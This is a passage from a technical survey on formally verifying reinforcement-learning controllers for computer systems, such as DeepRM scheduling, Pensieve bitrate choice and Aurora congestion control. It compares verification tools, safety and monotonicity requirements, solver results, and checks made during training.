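Aurora and Pensieve each manage a single connection, while DeepRM decides when each job starts on a cluster, a pool of computers shared by many jobs. DeepRM receives each job's processor and memory requirements, and its duration in time steps, when the job arrives. Once started, a job keeps its resources until it finishes. Mao and colleagues treat the cluster as one large machine, so only the total number of free units matters.

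### Images in, one choice out

The network's input is a set of small images. One image per resource shows the next 20 time steps as rows and the ten units of that resource as columns. Each running job has its own colour, so a pixel shows which job holds a given unit at a given step. Only a fixed number of waiting jobs get a slot with images of their own, where a job that needs two processor units for three steps appears as a block two pixels wide and three high. The network receives only a count of the other waiting jobs, called the backlog.

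The original DeepRM design has ten slots. With two resources, its input consists of 22 images of 200 pixels each and 60 values for the backlog, for a total of 4,460 inputs. The two whiRL studies of 2021 used five slots, which gives 2,460 inputs by the same count. Both totals are far larger than Aurora's 30, but DeepRM's network has only 20 hidden neurons.

The network outputs one value per slot and one for "wait". It can make several choices within one time step, because time advances only when it picks "wait" or a job that doesn't fit. Each job that fits gets the earliest start time from which the resources it needs are free for its whole duration. That start may be later than the current step.

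The reward for each time step is

*r* = −Σ 1/*T*ⱼ

where the sum covers every job in the system, waiting or running, and *T*ⱼ is the job's length in steps. Over a job's whole stay of *C*ⱼ steps this adds up to −*C*ⱼ/*T*ⱼ, the negative of its "slowdown". A one-step job that starts immediately has a slowdown of 1, and a single step of waiting doubles it. The same wait raises the slowdown of a 20-step job only from 1 to 1.05.

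### Four requirements

Kazak and colleagues wrote four safety properties for a cluster with ten units of processor capacity and ten units of memory, and Eliyahu and colleagues reused them. A small job needs one unit of each resource for one step, while a large job needs all the units for 20 steps.

| Property | Name in 2019 | Cluster | Queue | The policy should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | half used | five small jobs | schedule one of them |
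| 2 | A2 | empty | one large job | schedule it |
| 3 | B1 | full | five small jobs | wait |
| 4 | B2 | full | five large jobs | wait |

Neither kind of job occurs in the workload that Mao and colleagues describe. Jobs in that workload take between a quarter and a half of one resource and at most a tenth of the other, and last either 1 to 3 steps or 10 to 15. The large job fills all 400 pixels of its two slot images, while the biggest job in the workload fills about 90. If the checked networks were trained on the same workload, the queries test how they extrapolate.

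The queue and the backlog were easy to encode, because every input that describes them has one correct value. Resource use was harder to encode, because a unit in use can have any of a range of colours, so infinitely many sets of input values describe a processor that is 50% used. Kazak and colleagues therefore gave each resource input a lower and an upper bound that matched the situation, and the solver could assign any value in between.

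Every query took seconds, and every violation needed only one decision.

### Colours that change the decision

In 2019, the network that DeepRM's designers had released met only one of the four requirements, the large-job requirement A2. Kazak and colleagues also noticed that some values of the colour inputs could trigger a bad decision even when all other inputs stayed the same. The colours are there to make the images readable for people and should not affect scheduling.

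The network, however, uses each colour as a number in a weighted sum. Suppose one neuron adds up the ten processor pixels for the current step. Five units in use with a colour value of 0.8 give a sum of 4, and so do ten units in use with a value of 0.4. The neuron can therefore give the same output for a half-used cluster and a full one, and its output changes if the same jobs are given different colours.

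That explains how colours can matter, but the solver may have used colours that no real cluster would produce. For example, a job with four processor units and one unit of memory and a job with one processor unit and four units of memory together use exactly half of each resource. The real images contain two colours, and each job has the same colour in both images. Bounds on individual pixels allow every pixel to have a different value. Kazak and colleagues describe no constraint that makes the pixels of one job share a colour, so their counterexample to A1 may well be spurious.

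The pattern of the results adds to this suspicion. An empty cluster has no colours to choose, so if a free unit always has the value zero, the A2 query contains just one input, and running the network once would have given the same answer. All three requirements that did not fix the colours failed, although the two about a full cluster have another likely cause, discussed below.

A stricter query could require all pixels of one job to be equal, which is a linear constraint. For a given pair of running jobs, a solver isn't necessary, because a script could run the network on every way of colouring the two jobs differently. With a palette of 40 colours, for example, there are 1,560 such colourings.

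Simulation results also suggest that the fault in A1 is rare, if it is real. Mao and colleagues ran DeepRM at a load of 110% of the cluster's capacity and recorded which jobs it held back even though they would have fitted. About 0.5% of these jobs lasted one to three steps, although four in five arriving jobs were that short.

### Which property held in 2021?

For the 2021 study, Eliyahu and colleagues trained their own variant of DeepRM, which always takes the highest-valued option. They report counterexamples to properties 2, 3 and 4 and a proof of property 1. But they say the proof shows that a single large job in an empty cluster will be scheduled, which is property 2 in their list, so either the number or the description is wrong.

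The 2019 result supports the description because only the large-job requirement held then. But this evidence is weak, since the 2021 network came from a separate training run.

whiRL 2.0 points the other way. Amir and colleagues filled all five slots with identical jobs, either all small or all large, and let the inputs for resource use take any value from 0 to 1. They then proved, again in seconds, that "schedule job 2" always receives a higher value than "wait". With such a queue the network never waits, whether the cluster is empty, half used or full. Property 1 is one of these cases, so it holds for their network. Properties 3 and 4 fail, and not only for unusual inputs: the network makes the wrong choice in every state they describe.

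The proof covers real colours as well as unrealistic ones, so including the unrealistic ones does not undermine it. However, the formal definition lists ten inputs per resource, while the image has 200 pixels. According to a note, several network inputs can represent one variable. If all 20 time steps of a unit share a value, the proof covers only clusters whose use stays constant over those steps.

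Amir and colleagues say they used a DeepRM system with the same set-up as the whiRL study. If it was the same network, property 1 must have held in that study too, so the number is right and the description is probably left over from the 2019 results. They also give property 1 as the one that held, but they describe it as a queue of small jobs in an empty cluster, which mixes the conditions of properties 1 and 2. Their proof doesn't depend on that wording.

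| Property | Verily | whiRL, if the number is right | whiRL, if the description is right | whiRL 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: half used, five small jobs | violated | holds | violated | holds |
| 2: empty, one large job | holds | violated | holds | not covered |
| 3: full, five small jobs | violated | violated | violated | violated in every such state |
| 4: full, five large jobs | violated | violated | violated | violated in every such state |

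The number is more likely to be correct, but the two networks may have differed. Anyone could use the experiments in *whiRL 2.0 verification tool for deep reinforcement-learning systems* to give that network an input containing only one large job and see what it chooses.

Amir and colleagues conclude that the policy is biased towards job 2, but their proof establishes only that the network ranks job 2 above "wait". The network might rank job 1 or job 5 higher still. The five jobs are also identical, so the choice among them makes no difference.

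### Scheduling when the cluster is full

DeepRM violates property 4 when it chooses a job on a full cluster, but in its own environment this has no effect and cannot overload the machines. A large job needs all the units for 20 steps, so it fits into the 20-step image only if the image is empty. On a full cluster the choice is therefore invalid, and the clock advances exactly as if the network had chosen "wait".

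For small jobs, the outcome depends on what "full" means. If every unit is in use for all 20 steps, a small job doesn't fit either, and the clock advances. If the cluster is full now but will have a free unit in three steps, choosing the job is valid and reserves that unit. The job starts as early as it could have if the policy had waited, so choosing it now does it no harm.

The rule also explains why the policy never learned to wait. When no job fits, choosing "wait" and choosing any job in the queue lead to the same next state and the same reward. Training therefore gives the network no reason to distinguish between these actions, although properties 3 and 4 require it to. Amir and colleagues attribute the behaviour to a suboptimal policy, but choosing a job when nothing fits does not reduce the reward.

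This protection, however, comes from the program around the network. A different program might reject the invalid choice and query the network again without advancing the clock, in which case a policy that takes the highest-valued option would repeat the same choice forever. Both Kazak and colleagues and Eliyahu and colleagues caution that some of the systems they checked have built-in rules that override bad decisions. DeepRM's treatment of invalid choices has the same effect.

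The rule can even cause harm when the queue contains different kinds of jobs. Suppose half the cluster is free, slot 2 holds a job too large to fit, and the other slots hold small jobs that would fit. If the policy picks job 2, the choice is invalid, so the clock advances and the small jobs wait even though resources are free. None of the four properties covers this situation, and a query that checks only for the output "wait" would miss it.

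### Waiting when resources are free

Property 1 describes a case where waiting is clearly wrong. Five small jobs together need exactly the five free units of each resource, for one step only. New jobs appear only after the clock advances, and by then the small jobs would have finished, so starting them cannot delay any other job. Waiting one step doubles the slowdown of all five and reduces the reward by five points. If the 2019 counterexample is real, the policy has a fault, though a limited one if it waits only once. The fault would be more serious if the policy kept waiting until the running jobs ended, which could take 15 steps with the longest jobs in the original workload and raise each small job's slowdown to 16.

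No study searched for such a series of decisions in DeepRM. Kazak and colleagues mention a requirement that every job start within a set number of steps, but they did not test it. Testing it would first require changes to the transition relation described for whiRL. That relation leaves the queue unchanged after a "wait", although new jobs may arrive, and it has no rule for a job that doesn't fit. Neither gap affected the published results because each query covered a single decision.

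The right action in property 2 is less obvious, because DeepRM learned to hold large jobs back to keep room for short jobs that had yet to arrive. At 110% load, it did this in 23.4% of time steps, leaving a job waiting that would have fitted, nearly always a long one. This is one reason it achieved lower average slowdowns than schedulers that start whatever fits.

A large job that starts now blocks the cluster for 20 steps. If a small job arrives in each later step with a probability of 10%, the expected waiting time of those jobs adds up to 19 steps, which lowers the reward by 19 points. Holding the large job back lowers the reward by 0.05 points per step, or 2.5 points over 50 steps. Delay therefore increases the total reward if arrivals will soon stop, as they do in DeepRM's training episodes, which each have a fixed number of jobs. In a steady stream of arrivals, delay gains nothing,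 because the large job will block just as many small ones whenever it starts.

A policy that waits when the cluster is empty and one large job is queued may keep waiting indefinitely. If no new job arrives, the state doesn't change, so the network receives the same input and makes the same choice. During training, random sampling of actions would eventually end the wait, but a policy that always takes the highest-valued action would leave the job queued until another arrives. If the number in the whiRL paper is right, the 2021 network has this fault. Unrealistic colours in the input can't explain it, because the cluster is empty.

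Even a proof of property 2 would not guarantee that the large job starts, because Eliyahu and colleagues define the bad state as one in which the output is "wait". A network could satisfy the property by picking one of the four empty slots, which would advance the clock and leave the job in the queue. The output condition should require the large job's slot to have the highest value, which matches the 2019 wording that the network "always schedules that job".

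## Requirements over whole ranges of inputs

The hand-picked requirements for Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM cover only a few extreme situations. None of the requirements applies when a link has slight loss or a video buffer is half full, so a policy could meet them all and still behave erratically in ordinary use.

### How narrow the earlier requirements were

Zangooei and colleagues, who built diffRL to close this gap, call the earlier requirements "point properties". They define these as properties that fix both the state and the reference action to constants, and they write that whiRL can check only these. This understates what whiRL can check. Its Aurora queries let the latency gradients and latency ratios vary within a range, and on a lossy link they set no upper limit on the sending ratio. They also cover up to ten decisions in a row, whereas diffRL covers one. The label fits the Pensieve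 queries better, because they fix either the eight download times or the eight throughputs.

whiRL's ranges are nevertheless tiny. Its definition of a clear link, for example, excludes nearly all possible inputs. An earlier workshop paper from the same group put the criticism more accurately. Zangooei, Tahmasbi Arashloo and Boutaba (2023), in *Towards Verifying Monotonicity and Robustness Properties for Domain-Specific DRL Algorithms*, objected that earlier methods prescribe an output for a restricted part of the input space and do not examine how a change in the input changes the output.

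At least one result from 2021 covered the whole input space. In *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*, Dethise, Canini and Narodytska (2021) studied a Pensieve network with about 110,000 trainable parameters. Others had noticed that the network rarely selected one of its six bitrates. Dethise and colleagues proved that no input makes this bitrate the most likely choice, so a player that always takes the most likely choice uses only five bitrates. Checking a list of hand-picked situations would not have revealed this.

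Their tool also lets users state facts about the inputs, for example that the buffer cannot hold more than its capacity or that an input takes only certain values. It can also set limits from the lowest and highest values in a dataset. This speeds up the search and removes some impossible states, but a proof then covers only the range of conditions in the data, although unfamiliar conditions are the main reason for verifying a learned controller.

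### Comparing a policy with itself

Nobody knows the best bitrate for every state, but engineers do know how the choice should change when the state changes. If the throughput rises and everything else stays the same, the bitrate should not drop. diffRL turns such expectations into requirements by running the same policy π on two related inputs, a state *x* and a shifted state *x* + *s*:

*f*(π(*x*), π(*x* + *s*)) ≤ *d*, for every *x* in the chosen range and every permitted shift *s*

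The function *f* compares the two actions, and *d* is the tolerance. Neither *x* nor the correct action has to be known in advance. Different choices of *f* and *s* give the two kinds of requirement that Zangooei and colleagues tested:

| | Monotonicity | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted shift | one input rises by at most ε | every input changes by at most ε, up or down |
| Condition | π(*x*) − π(*x* + *s*) ≤ *d* | \|π(*x*) − π(*x* + *s*)\| ≤ *d* |
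| Meaning | a rise in the input never lowers the action by more than *d* | a small disturbance never changes the action by more than *d* |

The monotonicity condition in the table applies to an input whose increase should raise the action. For an input whose increase should lower it, such as packet loss, the two actions are swapped. The paper's general formula has the sign reversed, so it would limit rises in the action instead of falls, but the queries check the intended direction.

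Suppose that raising *x*₁ by at most 0.1 must never lower the output of the toy network from the earlier sections by more than a tolerance of 0.5. This requirement fails because the output drops from 1.8 at (0.1, −0.5) to 1.1 at (0.2, −0.5). With a tolerance of 0.7 it holds, because the output never falls more than seven times as fast as *x*₁ rises.

A robustness requirement needs some tolerance when the actions are discrete. Any policy that uses more than one action has a boundary where a tiny change in the input changes its choice, so every useful policy would fail with *d* = 0. Monotonicity does not need a tolerance, and setting it to zero would make the requirement much stronger. If no rise of up to ε ever lowers the action, then no larger rise does either, because a large rise is a series of small ones. This argument fails with a positive tolerance. A policy that may drop up to two bitrates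 for each rise of 0.01 could go from 4,300 to 1,850, 750 and then 300 kbps as the throughput input rises by 0.03.

The two kinds of requirement also overlap, because raising one input by at most ε is one of the disturbances that robustness covers. With the same ε and *d*, every violation of monotonicity therefore violates robustness too, so a proof of robustness proves monotonicity for every input.

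### One query per forbidden pair

Pensieve chooses the option with the highest output value, but neural network verifiers cannot directly express "whichever output is highest". In 2023 Zangooei and colleagues added variables that can only be 0 or 1 to identify the highest output in each copy of the network. The specialised verifiers did not accept such variables through their existing interfaces, so the team used Gurobi, a general-purpose optimisation solver. They stated two monotonicity requirements for Pensieve but checked only CMARS, which assigns blocks of radio capacity to groups of mobile users. A query took 0.87 seconds on average with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, but could take hours with larger layers.

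diffRL avoids the extra variables by splitting each requirement. It lists every pair of actions (*i*, *j*) that would break the requirement if the policy chose *i* for *x* and *j* for *x* + *s*. For each pair, it sends the solver a separate query with two sets of conditions, where *L*ₜ is the output value of option *t*:

- *L*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ *L*ₜ(*x*) for every option *t*
- *L*ⱼ(*x* + *s*) ≥ *L*ₜ(*x* + *s*) for every option *t*

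These are linear comparisons between known outputs, which most verifiers accept. The split is exact except when options tie. The requirement fails if any query is SAT and holds if all are UNSAT.

For Pensieve, Zangooei and colleagues set *d* to 3 bitrate levels and write that a change of more than *d* levels is a violation. However, the six forbidden pairs they list for monotonicity are 720p to 240p, 1080p to 240p or 360p, and 1440p to 240p, 360p or 480p. Three of these are drops of exactly three levels, so a violation means a change of three levels or more. The CMARS experiments follow the same pattern. Their stated tolerance is 8, and they have 28 forbidden pairs for 15 actions, which matches the number of pairs at least eight apart.

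Even this version is lenient, because it allows a policy to lower the bitrate from 4,300 to 1,850 kbps, a cut of 57%, in response to higher throughput. Forbidding every drop would take 15 queries instead of six.

### Two sizes of Pensieve

Zangooei and colleagues checked three requirements on Pensieve with ε = 0.01. *Capacity utilisation* means that a higher measured throughput must not lead to a much lower bitrate. *Rebuffering avoidance* means that a player with less video in its buffer must not choose a much higher bitrate. Both are monotonicity requirements with six queries each. The third requirement, *robustness*, has 12 queries because a forbidden change can go in either direction. The solvers had 600 seconds for each query.

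The team trained two versions of the network. The larger has 103,174 parameters, with 128 neurons in each building block of its layers, and the smaller has 27,142 parameters, with 64 neurons per block. Their rewards during training were nearly identical. For the capacity utilisation requirement, about 45% fewer queries remained undecided for the smaller network than for the larger one. The larger network still had a few violations of this requirement at the end of training.

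For the other two requirements, Zangooei and colleagues plot the number of queries with each outcome. The table shows the results for the finished networks when every input may vary over the middle 80% of its range:

| Requirement | Network | Proved safe | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffering avoidance | smaller | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Rebuffering avoidance | larger | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Robustness | smaller | 2 | 2 | 8 |
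| Robustness | larger | 6 | 2 | 4 |

A requirement fails if any one of its queries is violated, so both networks fail both requirements, whatever the outcome of the undecided queries.

The robustness violations may be the same faults as the monotonicity violations. Any violation of rebuffering avoidance also violates robustness, and swapping the two inputs turns a forbidden drop into a forbidden rise. One violated monotonicity query should therefore produce two violated robustness queries, as in the table. The Gurobi results for the two-layer CMARS networks show the same doubling. One network has seven violations of each monotonicity requirement and 14 of robustness, and the other has one of each monotonicity requirement and two of robustness.

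The table also weakens the case for small networks. The smaller Pensieve left 11 of these 18 queries undecided and the larger only six, the opposite of the result for capacity utilisation. The figure of 45% appears to combine several stages of training, while the table covers only the finished networks. Zangooei and colleagues note that the difficulty depends on the function a network has learned as well as on its size. A smaller network is probably still the better choice for a designer who wants a verifiable controller, provided it loses no reward, but it may make one requirement easier to verify without doing the same for another.

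It is harder to judge how serious the violations are, because a counterexample may start from a download history that could never occur. Pensieve's throughputs and download times depend on each other, so the earlier studies fixed one of the two. diffRL, as described, varies both without a constraint linking them. Zangooei and colleagues suggest ruling out unrealistic counterexamples by narrowing the input ranges, but separate limits on two inputs cannot enforce the relationship between them. The UNSAT answers still hold, as they do with any over-approximation.

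Another objection is that a drop can be reasonable when only an old measurement rises, because a link that was faster eight chunks ago and is otherwise unchanged looks more like one in decline. diffRL can exclude such histories with extra linear constraints on the trend. But a shift of 0.01 is hardly a trend, and even if it were, dropping three levels would be an overreaction.

### What a coverage of 60% leaves out

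Zangooei and colleagues ran each Pensieve check at several levels of coverage, from 60% to 100% of each input's range. At 60%, an input that can range from *a* to *b* is limited to the middle of its range, from *a* + 0.2(*b* − *a*) to *b* − 0.2(*b* − *a*). The solvers decided most queries at 60% and 80% but left many more undecided at 100%.

These percentages apply to each input separately, and Pensieve has 25 inputs. If all of them vary, 60% coverage per input includes 0.6²⁵ of the possible combinations, or about three in a million, and 80% coverage per input includes about 0.4%. "60% coverage" therefore means far less than a majority of states, though still far more than a hand-picked situation covers.

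The missing states are also the most important. If the buffer ranges from 0 to 60 seconds, the 60% level covers 12 to 48 seconds and the 80% level covers 6 to 54. Both exclude a player with only one four-second chunk left, which is in real danger of stalling and is the case rebuffering avoidance is meant for. The hand-picked requirements of 2019 and 2021 concentrated on such extremes, so the two approaches cover largely different states unless diffRL runs at or near full coverage.

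### Aurora at the edges of its range

Zangooei and colleagues' Aurora network differs considerably from those in the whiRL studies. It receives the last three sets of measurements instead of ten, so it has nine inputs, and it has three hidden layers of 128 ReLU neurons. One input is the share of sent packets that the receiver acknowledges, which is the inverse of the sending ratio.

Aurora has one continuous output, so there are no pairs of actions to list. The sender draws its action from a normal distribution with this output as its mean and a standard deviation of 0.5. A requirement cannot simply forbid a change of sign between *x* and *x* + *s*, because a tiny shift is enough to cause one when the output is near zero. Zangooei and colleagues therefore count a reversal only if the mean is at least 0.25 for one input and at most −0.25 for the other, which means a shift of 0.01 must move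 the output by at least 0.5.

The three requirements are:

- If a larger share of packets is acknowledged, the policy must not switch from speeding up to slowing down.
- If the latency ratio falls, the policy must not switch from speeding up to slowing down.
- If all inputs change slightly, the policy must not switch in either direction.

In the mildest possible violation of the first requirement, a sender at 1,000 packets per second has a mean output of 0.25 in one state, which raises its rate to about 1,006 with Aurora's usual scaling constant of 0.025. The other state differs only in that the share of acknowledged packets is one percentage point higher, yet the mean output is −0.25, which lowers the rate to about 994. These numbers are derived from the thresholds because Zangooei and colleagues do not print the inputs of their Aurora counterexamples.

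If the sender draws its actions at random, the signs of the two actions are not certain. Under the paper's formula, the probability that the first is positive and the second negative is Φ(0.5)², where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about 48%, although the figure in the text is about 40%. If both means were exactly zero, the probability would be 25%, so a violation at the threshold roughly doubles the chance of a reversal.

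All three requirements had the same outcome:

| Coverage of each input | Marabou | Gurobi | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | holds | holds | holds |
| 100% | undecided | violated | undecided |

The three requirements overlap, so the rows contain less evidence than three independent results would. At 70%, the proof of robustness also proves both monotonicity requirements, and at 100%, a violation of either monotonicity requirement is also a violation of robustness.

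With nine inputs, 70% of each range covers about 4% of the possible combinations. If the ranges are trimmed as they were for Pensieve, the proofs leave out the lowest and highest 15% of each input. If the acknowledged share ranges from 0 to 1, they then apply only when every measurement shows loss between 15% and 85%. They don't cover a link without loss or one with minimal delay, which puts the latency ratio at the bottom of its range. The idle link on which whiRL's Aurora kept slowing down is therefore excluded.

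Each violation at full coverage must involve at least one input near an end of its range, because the proofs at 70% rule out violations elsewhere. Such a state could describe an excellent link, where a reversal would be a serious fault, or a combination of extremes that no network produces. Readers could tell which if the nine numbers of each counterexample were printed, but not from the verdict alone.

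### Different solvers for different queries

Only Gurobi found the Aurora violations. Gurobi treats a query as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU that can be either active or inactive gets a variable that is 0 or 1. α,β-CROWN instead calculates bounds on the outputs and divides the inputs into smaller regions wherever these bounds are too loose to settle the query. It discards each region it proves safe and keeps dividing the rest.

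No solver was best throughout. Of the queries that were answered for the larger Pensieve, about 60% were answered by only one of the two solvers, while the other ran out of time. For the smaller Pensieve, the share was about 35%. Marabou could not be used on these networks because it does not support the way this version of Pensieve splits its input into groups, although whiRL had used Marabou on its own Pensieve network. On CMARS, where all three solvers could run, Gurobi decided every query for the networks with two hidden layers. For one of the networks with three, Marabou found violations that Gurobi did not find within the time limit.

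In the study's most striking counterexample, also from the CMARS results, a disturbance of 0.001 on a lightly loaded network moved the policy's choice from 3 blocks of radio capacity to 29, out of about 30. An operator who ran only one solver and treated "undecided" as "probably fine" could easily miss faults of this size.

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, compares solvers on common benchmarks, including NN4Sys, a set of neural networks for computer systems. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) lists only database tasks for NN4Sys. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) adds the choice of video bitrate, which is Pensieve's task. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that five of the 11 NN4Sys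 networks choose bitrates and the other six perform database tasks, so none controls congestion or schedules cluster jobs.

The requirements for the bitrate networks include monotonicity, which, as in diffRL, compares the same network on two inputs. Until 2026, the competition's standard file format could not describe such a comparison directly because it had no way to apply one network twice. Version 2.0 supports these comparisons, which should make it easier to try requirements like diffRL's on many solvers.

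α,β-CROWN came first in 2026, followed by Vibecheck and PyRAT. Marabou was not among the 13 tools in the ranking. The order reflects the total over all benchmarks, most of which have nothing to do with network controllers, so it does not establish which tool is best at checking a bitrate policy. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed the NN4Sys benchmark, together with researchers at Northeastern University. The scoring discourages guesswork, since a correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one costs 150 and a timeout costs nothing.

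Ladner and colleagues note that solvers and the software that runs a network do not always round numbers in the same way, so a counterexample very close to the limit may be valid in one program and invalid in another. This problem affects every study of this kind. whiRL's violation of Aurora's property 3, with an output of exactly 0, is a borderline case. The 2026 rules require the input of a counterexample to meet the specification exactly. If the recomputed output misses its limit by no more than 0.0001, the solver keeps its points, but the result no longer counts as evidence against a solver that reports a proof.

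### Policies that pass without working well

Zangooei and colleagues acknowledge that a network with constant output meets every monotonicity and robustness requirement. An Aurora that always returns −1 would pass all three of their tests at full coverage, and whiRL's property 1 also fails to catch it. A Pensieve that always chooses 300 kbps would pass as well. Zangooei and colleagues recommend the tests only for policies that already achieve a high reward in training, which rules out such extreme cases but not milder ones. A policy that never uses one of its options, like the Pensieve network that Dethise and colleagues examined, automatically passes every query in which that option appears. If the unused option were 300 or 4,300 kbps, the policy would automatically pass three of the six monotonicity queries.

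Hand-picked requirements fill this gap, and the two kinds can be combined. Suppose a proof shows that a policy chooses 4,300 kbps, the highest bitrate, in some state, and that a higher throughput never lowers its choice by even one level. The policy must then choose 4,300 kbps in every state that differs only in having a higher throughput, so one obvious case settles a range of less obvious ones. This works only with zero tolerance, which no published check of Pensieve has used.

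diffRL's formula also allows the second copy to be a different policy. Zangooei and colleagues suggest comparing a learned policy with a trusted baseline to find states in which they disagree strongly. A constant policy would fail this test, as long as the baseline reacts to its inputs. They do not report trying it.

The method does not fit DeepRM as it stands, because DeepRM's options are job slots, which have no order. Zangooei and colleagues leave unordered actions to future work, but a simple version for DeepRM seems feasible. The requirement that recolouring the running jobs must never change DeepRM's choice compares two inputs to one policy, as robustness does. With five slots and the option to wait, checking every possible change of choice would take 30 queries, or 15 if each pair of choices is checked in only one direction.

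The method is also limited because it compares single decisions, and small errors can add up over many of them. Zangooei and colleagues point out that the queries cover every state in the range, however the system got there, but they cover each decision separately. An Aurora policy whose output always lies between −0.2 and 0.2 never reaches the thresholds of ±0.25, so it passes all three tests. If its output stays at −0.2 on an idle link, its rate halves after 139 decisions, or about seven seconds with 50-millisecond steps.

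Comparing two runs of *k* decisions each would take 2*k* copies of the network. The Aurora network used with diffRL has 384 hidden neurons, so comparing two runs of five decisions would take 3,840. At full coverage, two of the three solvers could not handle even two copies, which have 768 hidden neurons in total.

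## Checking a policy while it is being trained

All the checks so far examined networks that had finished training. If a requirement fails at that stage, the designer has to change something, train again, and wait until the end to find out whether the new network is better. Eliyahu and colleagues suggested that designers instead write a list of requirements, run whiRL on the policy at intervals during training, and stop training only once the policy meets all of them. They compared the list to the acceptance tests that ordinary software has to pass.

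Without such a list, designers tend to stop training when the average reward levels off, even though the policy may still make bad mistakes in rare situations.

### A trial with Aurora and Pensieve

Eliyahu and colleagues checked Aurora and Pensieve during training, using the requirements from the earlier sections. They trained Aurora for seven episodes. After the first, the policy already met properties 1 and 4, which forbid it to hold its rate forever on a clear link and require it to slow down eventually under heavy loss. It never met properties 2 and 3, which require it to speed up eventually on a clear link and to slow down at once under heavy loss. They trained Pensieve for ten episodes, and the properties that held at the end had held from very early on.

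Eliyahu and colleagues do not say how long an episode is. It is presumably a long block of training with many simulated connections, so "after the first episode" may mean after a seventh of all the training.

If training had been set to continue until Aurora met all four properties, it would not have ended during the trial. Six more episodes repaired neither fault, which gives the designer reason to change the reward or the training data instead of waiting. But the trial seems to have used only one training run per controller, so it cannot show that the faults are permanent. Amir and colleagues reported a proof of property 2, using whiRL 2.0, for what was probably a different Aurora network, so some training runs may well produce a policy that meets it.

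"Held" has the same limits as before, because even for the finished network, whiRL had ruled out only loops of up to eight states for property 4. The *k*-induction proof of that property took 4.5 hours, so repeating it after each of seven episodes would take more than 31 hours if every proof took as long.

### Large penalties or easy requirements

Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the reward explains the pattern. The reward penalizes certain situations very heavily, such as a stalled video, so the network quickly learns the requirements about those situations but may fail to learn others even after long training.

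This explanation fits Aurora badly. On a 500-packet-per-second link, sending at half the capacity lowers the reward by 2,500 points per step, while sending at twice the capacity lowers it by 1,000. Training never removed the mistake of leaving capacity idle, even though it loses more reward. Sending at twice the capacity loses more only on links below 200 packets per second, which make up the slow end of the training range.

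The requirements that held early may have been easy to meet. Clear histories are so alike that a network's output hardly varies across them, and property 1 fails only if the output can be exactly 0, so an untrained network would probably pass it. A network that lowers its rate in most states passes property 4 and fails property 2, and a Pensieve that always chooses 300 kbps passes the requirement for poor conditions and fails the one for good conditions. A policy that is cautious in general could therefore produce much the same results without having learned anything about these situations. Running the same queries on the untrained networks would have tested this, but Eliyahu and colleagues do not report doing so.

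### Requirements that a policy meets and then breaks

Zangooei and colleagues used diffRL to check Pensieve at several points during training. They copied the policy once before any training and then at multiples of 10,000 training steps. On each copy they ran the six queries for capacity utilisation, the requirement that higher throughput must not lead to a much lower bitrate.

For the larger of the two networks, copies from early in training had the highest share of violations, and the share of queries proved safe grew as training went on. A few violations remained in the last copies. Some queries that the solvers had proved safe for an earlier copy were violated in a later one.

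Zangooei and colleagues attribute the reversals to the continued changes in the network's weights. A more specific cause may be that a policy automatically passes a query as long as it never chooses one of the query's two bitrates. Once the policy learns to use both, a violation becomes possible, so a query can turn from safe to violated while the policy as a whole improves. The verdicts alone are not enough to tell whether this happened.

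Zangooei and colleagues note that later policies can have more complicated boundaries between their choices, so the number of undecided queries also changes between checkpoints. A designer who watches only the number of violations could therefore mistake solver timeouts for an improvement in the policy.

Training can even move a policy further from meeting a requirement. In *C3*, Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) studied Orca, a congestion controller that combines a learned policy with CUBIC. During training, they measured how close the policy came to provably reacting correctly to high and low delay. This measure fell as Orca's ordinary reward rose, so longer training would have made the fault worse without any sign of it in the reward curve.

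### A proof covers one set of weights

A small training update can make a proven property false. The output of the toy network from the earlier sections never exceeds 4, whatever the inputs. If an update raises the constant in neuron *c* from 1 to 1.1, the inputs −0.4 and −1 give an output of 4.1. The proof of the bound applies only to the network before the update.

A designer who relies on an acceptance test must therefore deploy the exact copy that was tested. Any further training, even a short final round, requires a new test. Aurora's designers suggest retraining the policy as network conditions change, which would require a new test each time. Many single-decision queries take only seconds, so an operator could repeat them after every update. A proof that takes hours would suit a policy that changes weekly, but not one that changes every few minutes.

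A guarantee can hold throughout training if it comes from the network's structure. Zangooei and colleagues suggest policy networks that are monotone by design, though they did not build one. The simplest version allows no negative weights. Since ReLU never falls when its input rises, raising any input to such a network can never lower the output, whatever non-negative weights training produces. For Aurora's single output, this could guarantee that a higher share of acknowledged packets never lowers the rate change. Inputs that should have the opposite effect, such as delay, would have their signs reversed first.

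The simple version is not enough for Pensieve, which compares six outputs. If higher throughput raises all six outputs but the one for 300 kbps most, the player may still switch to the lowest bitrate. Restricting the weights could also prevent a network from learning some useful policies, and only an experiment could measure how much this would reduce the reward.

### Training on counterexamples

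One way to respond to a failed check is to train the policy on the counterexample. This is straightforward in supervised learning, because the designer can add the input to the training data with the correct answer. Yang and colleagues mention Ouroboros, an earlier system that does this for neural networks in computer systems, but its method of searching for counterexamples works only with supervised learning.

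In reinforcement learning, the training states come from a simulator, and the reward depends on what happens next. A counterexample for Aurora doesn't include the link's capacity or the sending rate, which the simulator needs to calculate the effect of an action, so the designer has to construct a situation that produces the counterexample's measurements. This is easy for the fault on clear links, where the designer can simulate a slow sender on a link without random loss. Such links may have been rare in Aurora's training, so adding more of them is a plausible repair. The counterexample to property 3 would be harder to reproduce, because its loss rate fluctuates and the simulator kept each link's capacity fixed.

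The solver can also return spurious counterexamples, such as a DeepRM cluster with impossible colours. The simulator can never reach such a state, so training the network on it would waste capacity. Correcting a single input also leaves similar inputs unchecked. The designer has to rerun every query after retraining, since the new weights may violate a requirement that the old ones met.

The whiRL and diffRL trials did not measure whether training on counterexamples works. Eliyahu and colleagues left this to future research in 2021, and Zangooei and colleagues still described it as a plan in 2026. Eliyahu and colleagues also did not test their suggested change to Pensieve's reward.

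### Choosing among trained copies

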